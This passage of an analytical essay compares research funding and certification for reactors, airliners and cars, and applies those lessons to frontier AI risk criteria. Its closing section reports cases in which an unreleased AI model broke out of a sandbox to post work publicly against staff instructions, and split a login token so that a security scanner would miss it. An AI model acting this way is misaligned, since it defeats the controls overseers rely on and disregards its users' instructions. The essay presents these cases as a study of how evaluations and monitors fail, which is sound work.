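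| Who chooses the question | The NRC and EPRI separately; both must agree on joint projects | Manufacturers, within the rules; the FAA for its own research | Carmakers and suppliers; NHTSA when it investigates a defect |
| Who does the work | Mostly national laboratories and contractors | Manufacturers, suppliers and FAA researchers | Companies and their consultants; occasionally another agency |
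| Who may publish | Each side, but early results of joint work need approval from both | Manufacturers keep most of their data private; the FAA publishes test reports | Companies decide, and can have trade secrets removed from official reports |
| Recent budget | $971.5 million (whole NRC, fiscal 2026) | €1.46 million (MLEAP, 2022–24) | €34.5 million (PEGASUS, 2016–19) |

### Fees that buy no control

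The companies that the NRC regulates pay for most of its work, including its research. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency must recover about $818.8 million, or 84% of its budget, in fees. About $188.2 million of this comes from service fees, which the NRC charges for specific reviews and inspections. The other $630.6 million comes from annual fees on licence holders.

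This means industry pays for most of the NRC's research, but Congress sets the budget, and a licence holder owes its annual fee whether or not it likes what the NRC studies. It can't withdraw its share from an experiment that might lead to a stricter rule. It can lobby Congress for a smaller NRC budget, though, and the fees give it a financial reason to do so.

Fees are a poor way to fund research on reactors that nobody has yet applied to build, so the law exempts some activities from fee recovery and has taxpayers fund them. In 2026 these activities cost $152.6 million. Preparing to regulate advanced reactors accounts for $19.2 million of that, down from $23.8 million the year before. University research is another exempt category, but none of the 2026 money is in it.

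In August 2026 the NRC also began capping the service fees for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. It expects the caps to make costs predictable and reviews more efficient. The caps could also discourage checking, because once a review reaches its cap, the NRC has to fund any further confirmatory calculations from another source. It is too early to know whether they will.

Choosing a research question achieves little if nobody funds the research. The U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Safety Research, Development, and Demonstration Act of 1980* (1980) required the Energy Department to run a five-year programme of reactor safety research, coordinate it with the NRC and share the results with industry and the public. The topics included the performance, training and staffing of reactor operators, which the NRC was neglecting by 1986. But Congress left the funding to later legislation. By fiscal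 1986, the year after the five-year term ended, most of the department's civilian nuclear research money was for advanced reactors.

### Shared data and separate conclusions

The NRC and EPRI often need the same experiments, and paying for them twice would be wasteful. When they began to plan closer cooperation in the 1990s, the Commission told its staff to consider "independence, and public perception", according to an NRC staff paper (1997). They signed their first agreement in 1997. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement* reported that they renewed it in 2021 until 30 September 2026. It is unclear from public sources whether they have renewed it again.

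The 2021 *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperative Nuclear Safety Research* allows the NRC and EPRI to plan an experiment together, share its cost and check that the data are sound, but not to jointly interpret the data or decide together what the results imply for a regulation. EPRI also needs the NRC's written approval before it can claim that the agency endorses a study.

Suppose the NRC and EPRI together heat twenty electrical cables in a furnace to learn how a fire would affect them. The cables fail at 400 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. EPRI might argue for a limit of 380 °C because plants have backup cables. The NRC might prefer 360 °C, two standard deviations below the average. Each can check the other's reasoning against the same measurements, so they disagree only about how much margin a plant needs, which is a regulatory question.

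Interpreting the data separately does not help if the data have a gap. If all twenty cables were new, neither limit would account for thirty years of ageing. The 17% limit on cladding oxidation had a similar weakness, because the experiments behind it used cladding that had never been in a reactor.

The agreement also gives industry some influence over which questions are studied. A joint project has to interest both sides, so if EPRI does not want to study something, the NRC has to pay for it alone. Either side can leave a project with 30 days' notice, although the other may continue and then controls the later results. For research on new fuels, NRC staff planned to join EPRI-sponsored expert panels that would help define how to measure the fuel's performance. This makes technical sense, but the choice of measure can decide much of the conclusion before anyone interprets the data.

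Publication is a smaller concern, because both sides may distribute the final reports, apart from proprietary information. Until then, they normally withhold the data, and a journal article or conference paper needs approval from a senior manager on each side. Either side can therefore delay an awkward result, but would find it hard to suppress once a final report exists.

Countries pool money in a similar way through joint projects of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The best known is the Halden project in Norway, which began in 1958 and used a small research reactor to test fuel. Regulators, laboratories, electricity companies and fuel makers from about twenty countries took part. In a Halden test in 2006, heavily used fuel broke into small pieces during a simulated loss of coolant, which helped to make the NRC concerned about fuel escaping. Each regulator could decide for itself what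 the result meant for its own reactors. But the members all depended on one ageing reactor, which closed permanently in 2018. The NRC and EPRI have since planned to discuss paying jointly for American participation in other OECD projects.

### Fuel tanks after TWA 800

In aviation, manufacturers pay for most of the evidence because they have to show that their aircraft comply. The FAA also has its own researchers at a technical centre in New Jersey. Their work on fuel tanks is probably the clearest case of a regulator's research changing an industry conclusion.

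On 17 July 1996 the centre fuel tank of a Boeing 747, TWA Flight 800, exploded soon after take-off from New York. All 230 people on board died. The tank held little fuel and was full of flammable vapour, but investigators never established with certainty what ignited the vapour.

A fuel tank explosion needs fuel vapour, oxygen and a source of ignition. Since the start of the jet age, the FAA had assumed that the vapour would always be flammable and had focused on removing ignition sources. In December 1996 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not write the rules, recommended reducing the flammable vapour as well. It later called relying on ignition control alone "fundamentally flawed".

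The FAA's proposed rule *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) describes a manufacturer that had put the chance of an ignition source developing at one in a billion flight hours, which met the regulator's numerical target. The manufacturer's analysis was badly wrong. A stricter review of the same aircraft models found about 80 new unsafe conditions.

One way to prevent an explosion is *inerting*, which means replacing enough of the oxygen in the tank with nitrogen that the vapour cannot burn. The FAA asked an advisory committee to study this and other options. Two aerospace manufacturers' associations, one American and one European, chaired the committee's first working group, which also included airlines, pilots, oil companies and regulators.

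The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998), written under a six-month deadline, estimated that on-board inerting or foam would cost at least $20 billion over ten years. The FAA initially estimated that future explosions would cost $2 billion over the same period. The working group supported a rule for new designs and asked for more research on cheaper options for existing ones.

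A second group studied only inerting. About 70 experts spent more than 50,000 hours on it, according to the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001). They found that on-board systems on existing aircraft would need more pressurised air than the engines could spare, might not fit, and would often break down. The group could not find "any practical way" to implement the designs it had studied.

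Many of the members worked for companies that would have had to pay for inerting, but there is little sign that they hid anything. The second group used the FAA's own research, including flight tests the agency and industry had just completed, and called for more research. Its conclusion was about the designs it considered.

FAA researchers then changed the design. They started by asking how little oxygen was little enough. Military systems, which had to protect tanks from gunfire, aimed for no more than 9%. The FAA's tests showed that 12% would do at sea level against the weaker sparks that a fault in an airliner might cause. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the system supplies gas with 5% oxygen, and the gas mixes evenly with the air in the tank, which starts at 21%. After the system has supplied *V* times the volume of that air space, the percentage of oxygen left is

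5 + 16*e*^(−*V*)

Getting down to 9% takes *V* = ln 4, or about 1.39. Getting down to 12% takes ln(16/7), or about 0.83, which is 40% less gas. (The calculation ignores oxygen that bubbles out of the fuel.)

Earlier designs also needed a heavy compressor to push air through the hollow fibres that separate out the nitrogen. The researchers found that they could use air the aircraft already had under pressure instead. By May 2002 they had a system for the centre tank that, on the FAA's later estimate, would weigh 100 to 250 pounds and cost $140,000 to $225,000 to buy and install. For the 3,800 aircraft the FAA first expected to be affected, that comes to between $530 million and $855 million. The $20 billion estimate isn't directly comparable because it was for a broader programme over ten years, but the difference is far too large for that to explain all of it.

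In November 2002, seventeen months after the second group's report, Boeing applied to install the system on the 747. The FAA did not propose a rule until November 2005, and it issued the final one on 21 July 2008, twelve years after the accident. A columnist for AIN (2011) praised the agency for developing the system itself but pointed out that NASA had taken less time to put a man on the Moon.

FAA researchers spent years working on the system with colleagues at Boeing, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, so this was not a case of the regulator against the industry. The idea of using hollow fibres had come from public comments in 1997. The FAA's contribution was to keep testing the assumptions behind the committee's negative answer after the committee had finished. Boeing might eventually have simplified the design without the FAA, but in 2001 no rule gave the company much reason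 to try.

### The argument over one percentage

The dispute over inerting continued after the technology became cheaper. Since 2001 the FAA had also required manufacturers to find and fix ignition sources, and the benefit of inerting depended on how well those fixes would work. If they prevent a share *e* of future explosions, inerting can prevent at most the remaining 1 − *e*.

| Who proposed the figure | Explosions prevented by ignition control (*e*) | Left for inerting to prevent |
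|---|---|---|
| FAA | 50% | 50% |
| Airbus | 75–90% | 10–25% |
| Air Transport Association (US airlines) | 90% | 10% |

If the airlines' figure was right, inerting would bring only a fifth of the benefit the FAA expected. Airbus and the airlines' association argued that this was too little to justify the cost and asked the FAA to withdraw the proposal.

In its final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), the FAA kept its 50% estimate. It noted that the airlines' association had submitted no data for the higher figure, and that Sandia National Laboratories had found 50% reasonable and 75% too optimistic. The best evidence for the lower figure was that people kept finding ignition sources that the manufacturers' reviews had missed. On the Airbus A320, for example, a badly installed screw could fall into the windings of a fuel pump and cause a spark.

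The FAA did accept Boeing's argument about another number, the explosion rate for aircraft with heated centre tanks. It had assumed one explosion per 60 million flight hours, and it agreed that one per 100 million was more accurate. This weakened the agency's own case, which is some evidence that it was not simply defending a decision it had already made.

Airbus and several airlines also claimed that Airbus aircraft were safer. According to the 2005 proposal, none had suffered a tank explosion in about 65 million flight hours. Even at Boeing's rate, the chance of no explosions in that time is exp(−0.65), or about 52%, so Airbus aircraft could easily have had this record without being any safer.

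The final rule limits how much of the time a tank may contain flammable vapour, and lets manufacturers choose inerting or another method. The FAA expected it to affect about 2,700 existing aircraft and 2,300 new ones, and to prevent one or two accidents in 35 years. AIN (2007) reported that European regulators initially preferred to require inerting only on aircraft still in production, which would cost less but improve safety less. The research had made inerting affordable, but regulators still had to decide how much airlines should pay to prevent a rare accident.

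### Toyota and the borrowed experts

Carmakers and their suppliers pay for most research on car safety, though governments help pay for some joint projects, such as PEGASUS. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in 2010, when NHTSA had to assess a manufacturer's electronics.

Toyota had recalled millions of cars because a floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers and members of Congress suspected another cause, the software. In these cars a sensor measures the pedal's position and a computer controls how far the throttle opens, so a software error could in principle make the car accelerate with nobody touching the pedal.

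Toyota's lawyers hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which reported in February 2010 that it could not make the electronics cause unintended acceleration. Critics gave this finding little weight because Toyota was paying. NHTSA did not have enough specialists to settle the matter itself, so it asked NASA for help.

NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the problem and analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed cases. They warned that this did not rule out such a fault, because no realistic amount of testing could do so for such a complex system.

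The government paid for the inquiry and chose the question, and NASA had no financial stake in car sales. But NASA's engineers depended on Toyota for the code, and the government redacted parts of the published report to protect Toyota's trade secrets, so outsiders could not fully check the work. Researchers who test an AI developer's unreleased models may face the same restrictions, whoever funds them.

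In 2012 a committee of the National Academies concluded that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation, but that the agency needed to know much more about how carmakers design electronics and make sure they are safe. The committee did not think NHTSA could realistically employ a specialist in every relevant technology, and recommended a standing panel of outside experts.

In 2013, after NASA's report, an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal 2007 crash. Software experts for the plaintiffs had testified that they found serious defects in the throttle code. They had spent longer with the code than NASA had, but they were working for one side, and a verdict about one crash doesn't show that NASA was wrong. Still, it is a reason to treat a ten-month review, even by good engineers, as a partial inspection of the software.

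NHTSA could at least borrow NASA's engineers once the problem had become a national scandal. But a regulator that has to borrow expertise will have more trouble noticing a problem before it becomes a scandal, because it takes some expertise to recognize that there is a question to ask.

### Does the source of the money change the answer?

There is very little comparative evidence for these industries. In medicine, reviewers have compared large numbers of drug trials and found that trials sponsored by manufacturers favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. Nobody seems to have done the same for research on reactors, aircraft or cars, where there are far fewer studies and hardly any two address the same question.

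That leaves a few disputes in which the regulator and the industry each funded work on the same question. EPRI's contractor thought the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had overestimated the risk, while the NRC's review group could not tell whether it had. Airbus and the airlines gave more optimistic figures on fuel tanks than the FAA and Sandia did. Toyota's consultants and NASA broadly agreed about the company's throttles. The first two cases fit the suspicion that industry-funded research tends to reach reassuring conclusions, but all three are famous because people were already arguing about them, so they cannot show how often this happens.

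The evidence that regulators have their own biases is at least as good. The NRC focused most of its early research on large pipe breaks, and the FAA spent decades studying ignition sources while assuming flammable vapour would be present. Both had public money and no product to sell, yet they studied the dangers their rules already addressed until an accident, and in the FAA's case also a separate investigating body, led them to change. Public money is also easy to cut, as happened to the NRC's research in the 1980s and may be happening again in the 2026 reorganisation.

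Industry has data that regulators cannot get elsewhere. It moves slowly towards answers that would only cost it money, but much faster when it wants a result. Boeing went from a committee's negative verdict to an application in seventeen months, and Airbus was using formal proof on its aircraft software a decade before detailed guidance existed.

These cases suggest that the source of the money matters less than who chooses the research questions and whether the regulator employs people who can judge the answers. The NRC's annual fees are reasonable by that standard, because companies have to pay for research they cannot steer. But this arrangement protects only the research the agency decides to do. In 1986 the NRC had the money and authority to study reactor operators, but it spent almost nothing on that research.

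## How much of the safety record certification explains

Certification research is a useful precedent for AI only if certification made reactors, aircraft and cars safer. Flying became extremely safe while regulators demanded this evidence, but engines, radar, weather forecasts and pilot training also improved over the same decades.

Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Over the five years to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–16. In 1929 there was about one fatal accident for every million miles flown. John Downer calculates in his *Book Review* of a study of airline safety that the 1929 rate would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year today.

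The industries measure safety differently, so the last column of this table converts each rate to hours, assuming two-hour flights and cars that average 30 miles per hour.

| | Recorded rate | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners, 2021–25 | One fatal accident per 5.6 million flights | One per 11 million hours |
| Reactors worldwide, up to 2011 | One serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years | One per 26 million hours |
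| American cars | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | One death per 3 million hours |

The table can't be used to rank the industries, because a fatal crash, a meltdown and a single death are very different events. The reactor figure is also very uncertain. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) takes it from the physicist M. V. Ramana and cites another estimate of one meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. The world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by 2011, so Ramana's rate corresponds to about five meltdowns, three of them caused by the tsunami at Fukushima. Even if all five had been unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one meltdown per 1,200 reactor-years to one per 9,000.

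### Why rare accidents say little about causes

IATA reports that airlines had one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. When accidents are this rare, the annual count varies mostly by chance, so the increase does not mean that certification became eight times worse.

Suppose a new certification rule prevents a fifth of fatal accidents, which cuts the average from 6 a year to 4.8. If accidents happen independently, comparing *n* years before the rule with *n* years after gives an expected difference of 1.2*n* accidents, with a standard deviation of √(10.8*n*). The expected difference reaches two standard deviations only when *n* is 30, which requires 30 years of data on each side of the rule. Airlines would replace their fleets several times over those sixty years, so nobody could credit the improvement to one rule.

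Between 2021 and 2025, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines' jets had 0.14, according to IATA. Airlines in both regions fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models under the same type certificates, so design certification can't explain the 38-fold gap. Maintenance, runways, training and the age of the aircraft are more likely causes. The most common accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear problems, aircraft running off runways and damage on the ground.

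This comparison explains the differences between airlines, but not why the best of them have so few accidents. All these jets passed certification, and there is no uncertified fleet to compare them with. The National Academies took the small share of accidents involving aircraft system malfunctions as a sign that the FAA's process was highly effective. Good certification would keep that share small, but careful manufacturers could also do so on their own.

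### Downer's argument

Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks formal assessment gets too much of the credit. Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) develops an argument that he had set out in the 2017 paper. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests and models cannot establish extreme reliability before a product enters service.
2. Airliners achieve it anyway, because their designs change slowly and engineers learn from a huge amount of flying.
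3. Reactors have neither advantage.
4. So formal assessment has not earned the credit it gets for aviation's record, and that record is no reason to trust similar calculations about reactors.

Failure-free testing would take too long, so regulators test components and multiply their failure rates. The first premise also covers the weakness of this method, which works only if the tests resemble real use in every way that matters. Downer gives the example of the FAA's bird tests, in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Birds also fly in flocks, so one engine's failure is not independent of another's. Such doubts could easily undermine a claim of one failure in a billion hours, though they hardly matter for a claim of one in 10,000.

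To support the second premise, Downer points out that manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both saved fuel. *Design stability*, the degree to which a new product repeats earlier designs, keeps old evidence relevant. For example, engineers learned from the break-up of Comet airliners in the 1950s that square window corners concentrate stress, and the lesson applies today because airliners are still pressurised metal or composite tubes with windows.

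Downer's main test case is Concorde, because it broke with the standard design. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, which he considers at least ten times worse than ordinary airliners. An ordinary jet with one fatal crash per million flights would have had about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights, so Concorde was probably less safe, but one crash is too little evidence to say by how much. The crash also doesn't fit the theory perfectly. It began with a burst tyre, a hazard already known from 1979, when debris from another burst tyre punctured a Concorde's fuel tanks. The changes made after that incident were not enough to prevent the crash.

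The third premise is the easiest to defend. In 2011 there were only about 400 commercial reactors, of several types and generations, each adapted to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the accidents had little bearing on other designs. Downer replies that, by the same logic, a reactor's accident-free years have little bearing on other designs either.

### What certification adds to experience

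Certification enforces much of the learning that Downer describes. After an accident, the FAA can order every owner of a model to fix the fault, even those who would rather not pay. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that manufacturers study the failures of their earlier models, and that the FAA often adds special conditions when service experience or a new technology warrants them. These conditions make new designs more expensive, which also helps keep designs stable.

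In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer accepts part of this. He calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital, but argues that rules can't guarantee good judgement. A regulator can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but it can't define "light modification" precisely enough to stop a company from exploiting the term. He thinks the decisive factor was companies' willingness to give up profitable innovations and investigate their own mistakes.

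The disagreement is partly about what counts as certification. Downer is probably right that the calculations made before a product enters service cannot explain a record this good. But if certification also includes the duty to report failures, compulsory repairs and extra conditions for new technology, much of what he calls learning from experience happens through certification.

His argument also leaves out the faults that analysis can find before they cause accidents, even if it cannot prove that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. The TWA 800 disaster prompted a stricter review of fuel tanks, which used analysis to find about 80 unsafe conditions, most of which had not caused an explosion.

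Reactor safety is somewhat easier to assess than Downer implies, because pumps, valves and generators have long service records. But those records help less with events that disable many components at once, and gathering enough evidence from whole reactors takes a very long time. Showing with 95% confidence that meltdowns happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years requires 30,000 reactor-years without one, or 75 years with 400 reactors running.

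### Good software and weak evidence for the rules

Software is a useful test of Downer's argument because its development standards are so detailed. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the result of a two-year committee study, found little evidence that following a prescribed process makes software more dependable, partly because few organisations collect good data on software failures. Ganssle, an engineer who wrote about the report, makes the same complaint about MC/DC testing.

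The National Research Council committee recommended judging software by direct evidence about what it does. A developer would state the properties the system must have and the assumptions made about its surroundings, then support them with testing, analysis and some evidence about the development process. Together these form a *dependability case*, which closely resembles a safety case. An outsider should be able to review it for at most about a tenth of what it cost to write. The committee also wanted dependability judged for the whole system, including the people who use it, rather than by the number of bugs in the code.

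Rushby, a member of the committee, has observed elsewhere that certified avionics software nonetheless has a strong record. Code that didn't meet its requirements has caused very few fatal airliner crashes, if any.

The two findings are compatible. For the most critical software, companies apply all 71 of the standard's objectives together, so a good record cannot show which of them help. The record may also reflect experienced engineers, the reuse of proven designs, backup systems, and pilots who sometimes rescue a flight after a fault. The record is a reason not to discard the standard casually, but it does not show that another industry could copy the objectives and get the same result.

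### Correct code in the 737 MAX

The record also looks better because it includes only failures to meet requirements. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In each, a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the airflow. The software met Boeing's specification, which allowed it to act on a single sensor, repeatedly, and with enough force to overwhelm the crew.

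In its safety assessment, Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator, but without the false stall warning and other alerts that the failed sensor would set off at the same time.

The rating greatly affected the evidence Boeing needed. If such a sensor gave a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours, the design would roughly meet the usual target for a major failure. The target for a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times stricter, so the design would meet it only if crews lost control in at most one in 10,000 such failures. Three airline crews are known to have faced the problem before regulators grounded the aircraft, and two of them crashed. More testing of the code would not have corrected the rating.

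Delegated approval made the mistake harder to catch. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve evidence on its behalf, and it had delegated approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS. During development, Boeing made the system much more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

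Regulators delegate because manufacturers understand their aircraft best and no agency could check every part. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, calls this "regulating the social in lieu of the technical", meaning the FAA judges the people because it cannot judge all of their work. Delegation is decades old and coexisted with aviation's excellent safety record, so it can't fully explain the crashes. FAA guidance also allowed Boeing's assumption about pilots, and a government engineer might have accepted it too. But delegation left fewer people outside the company who could question it. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated approvals and required more disclosure about systems like MCAS.

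The MAX complicates both sides of the debate about Downer. Certifying it as a derivative of a 1960s aircraft saved money and spared airlines expensive pilot training. The rules therefore gave Boeing a reason to make the design appear stable by presenting a new system as a minor change.

Learning from experience also failed. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. It estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its life. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came five months after the first.

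### The Nimrod safety case

The MAX had no safety case, but one might not have helped. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe.

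The people who prepared the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and they treated their task as documenting its safety. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the case was still accepted. The defence company QinetiQ, an independent adviser, was supposed to challenge the work but did not do so properly.

The Nimrod's long service is the kind of evidence that Downer values, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed. The fleet had only a few dozen aircraft, and engineers added the hot-air system and the refuelling equipment after the Nimrod entered service, so some of the thirty years of experience came from aircraft without these parts.

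Leveson argued in 2011 that even careful engineers are prone to *confirmation bias* when they write a safety case. They have to show that a system is safe, and people given a conclusion to support tend to look for evidence that fits it and explain away the rest. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, by working out how it could cause harm and what would prevent that.

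Given the same test results, a team told to argue that the Nimrod was safe could cite thirty years without such a fire, while a team told to look for ways to destroy the aircraft would ask where fuel could leak and what it might touch. The second team would still have to decide when to stop looking, and by stopping it too would be claiming that the aircraft was safe enough.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod case was a bad safety case. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can turn into paperwork when organisations adopt the document without the attitude behind it. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers already call this failure "paper safety" or "shelf-ware". Defenders also consider independent challenge, and updating the case until the system is retired, to be part of the method. A written argument also lets critics dispute a particular claim or assumption instead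 of searching through thousands of test results.

This is a good answer to the claim that safety cases always mislead, but it makes the method hard to test, because no accident can count against the method if every failed case is treated as a misuse of it. The Nimrod had an independent adviser on paper, so a regulator also needs some way to tell, before an accident, whether an adviser has really challenged a safety case or only signed it. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", which would at least have changed the conclusion that writers set out to support. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

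### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of safety cases on accident rates. Habli and colleagues cite critics who complained in 2011, 2017 and 2020 about the lack of robust evidence. Much of the existing research collects practitioners' opinions or explains how to write a better safety case.

British industries usually adopted safety cases after a disaster, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. If an industry has a disaster once every thirty years on average and adopts safety cases right after one, the ten years before the change are certain to include a disaster, while the next ten have a 72% chance (*e*^(−1/3)) of passing without one, even if safety cases do nothing. After Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people, the offshore industry also changed its regulator, equipment and emergency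 procedures, so a lower accident rate would not show which change had helped.

Experiments could avoid this problem by measuring something more common than accidents. For example, researchers could give many engineering teams the same design with twenty known flaws, and randomly assign some to write a safety case and others to carry out the hazard analysis Leveson prefers. Counting the flaws each team found would test her claim about confirmation bias directly. Adding an independent reviewer to half the teams would test the defenders' reply. The results would be better evidence than the safety-case approach has had in sixty years of use, though they would not prove that either method prevents accidents.

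## Technical conditions for certification to guide research, and where frontier AI stands

The demand for evidence about emergency cooling led to about twenty years of useful experiments, while the Nimrod safety case taught its writers very little about the aircraft. Part of that difference was institutional, but part of it was technical. Certification seems to guide research best when

- the regulator can state an acceptance criterion that someone can measure,
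- tests predict how the product behaves in use,
- the product doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it,
- designs change slowly enough for old evidence to stay relevant, and
- scientists understand how failures arise.

These conditions are an inference from three industries, not an established theory. None of the three industries met every condition from the start, and frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of the conditions yet.

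### A limit that someone can measure

The 2,200 °F limit on cladding temperature gave researchers a measurable target. Instruments could measure the temperature, and experiments had linked it to brittle cladding, so two laboratories that disagreed about a reactor could find out which was wrong. Automated driving has no equivalent, since the new UN rules set no quantitative level of performance. "Acceptably low misalignment risk" is even harder to use as a target because it has no agreed unit or instrument, and nobody has shown how the measured behaviour of today's models relates to the chance of a disaster.

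AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that a model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario. Two careful people could apply this rule to the same model and disagree, and it isn't obvious what measurement would show who was right.

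Some laws and policies do contain numbers. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (cited in Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). But these figures describe the size of the harm, and an acceptance criterion also needs a probability. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe by examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticised that version partly because it set its quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification.

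AI developers also differ from other industries by asking how much risk a new model adds beyond what existing technology already allows, instead of how much total risk is acceptable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). If ten successive models each raise a risk by 10%, each increase looks small, but the final risk is 2.6 times the original.

Researchers have begun to estimate the total. Jackson and colleagues compare two methods that members of their own group helped develop. In one, analysts split a threat into steps and estimate how often attackers try and how likely each step is to succeed. Experts then judge how much a model with given test scores would change those estimates. Suppose 1,000 groups a year attempt a cyberattack with three steps, which succeed 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. One attempt in 1,000 gets through all three, so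 about one attack a year succeeds. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises each success rate by half, the number of successful attacks a year rises to about 2 × 1.5³, or 6.75. The other method uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes linked by probabilities, to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold that would trigger a pause or an audit.

The margin of error in both methods can be much larger than it looks, as the Lewis committee found with the Reactor Safety Study. Most current models treat their estimates as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with the others too. If all four estimates in the example were too low by a factor of two, the result would be too low by a factor of 16. Estimating what attackers could do without AI will also get harder, because fewer of them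 will work without it.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a method that requires less precision. Analysts put likelihood and severity into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the assumptions behind each choice. The researchers accept that a neural network, unlike a power grid, does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and that it may fail in ways that the analysts' diagram leaves out. Such an assessment could still help rank risks, which is also what the 1975 reactor study did best.

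A measurable criterion is more realistic for a narrower risk than for misalignment as a whole. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with the new model. An automatic monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could require a rate below 0.1% of tasks. Sol would fail with a rate of 0.135%, while Astra would pass because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.09%.

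A limit on the rate of flagged coding actions would be a measurable criterion. Tests on cladding linked the reactor criterion to harm, but no experiment yet links the rate of flagged actions to the chance of something much worse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for such uncertainty. This is sensible, but it is hard to choose a margin without some idea of how the rate relates to the risk.

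### Failures that the tests missed

The FAA's oxygen tests predicted well enough what would protect an airliner's fuel tank, but the small Semiscale tests predicted poorly how a full-size reactor would behave.

In 2026, OpenAI's existing evaluations clearly failed to predict unwanted behaviour in an unreleased model that could work on one problem for a very long time. In one case described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff with access to the model asked it to improve on a public benchmark and post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions asked for a submission on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

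In another case, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. Checks on single actions often miss this kind of behaviour because each step can look acceptable on its own.

The old evaluations probably missed these failures because earlier models were not persistent enough to produce them. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be of low severity. This resembles how aviation authorities add conditions after an accident, though it took weeks instead of years. But OpenAI chose the cases and judged the results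 itself, and it accepts that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

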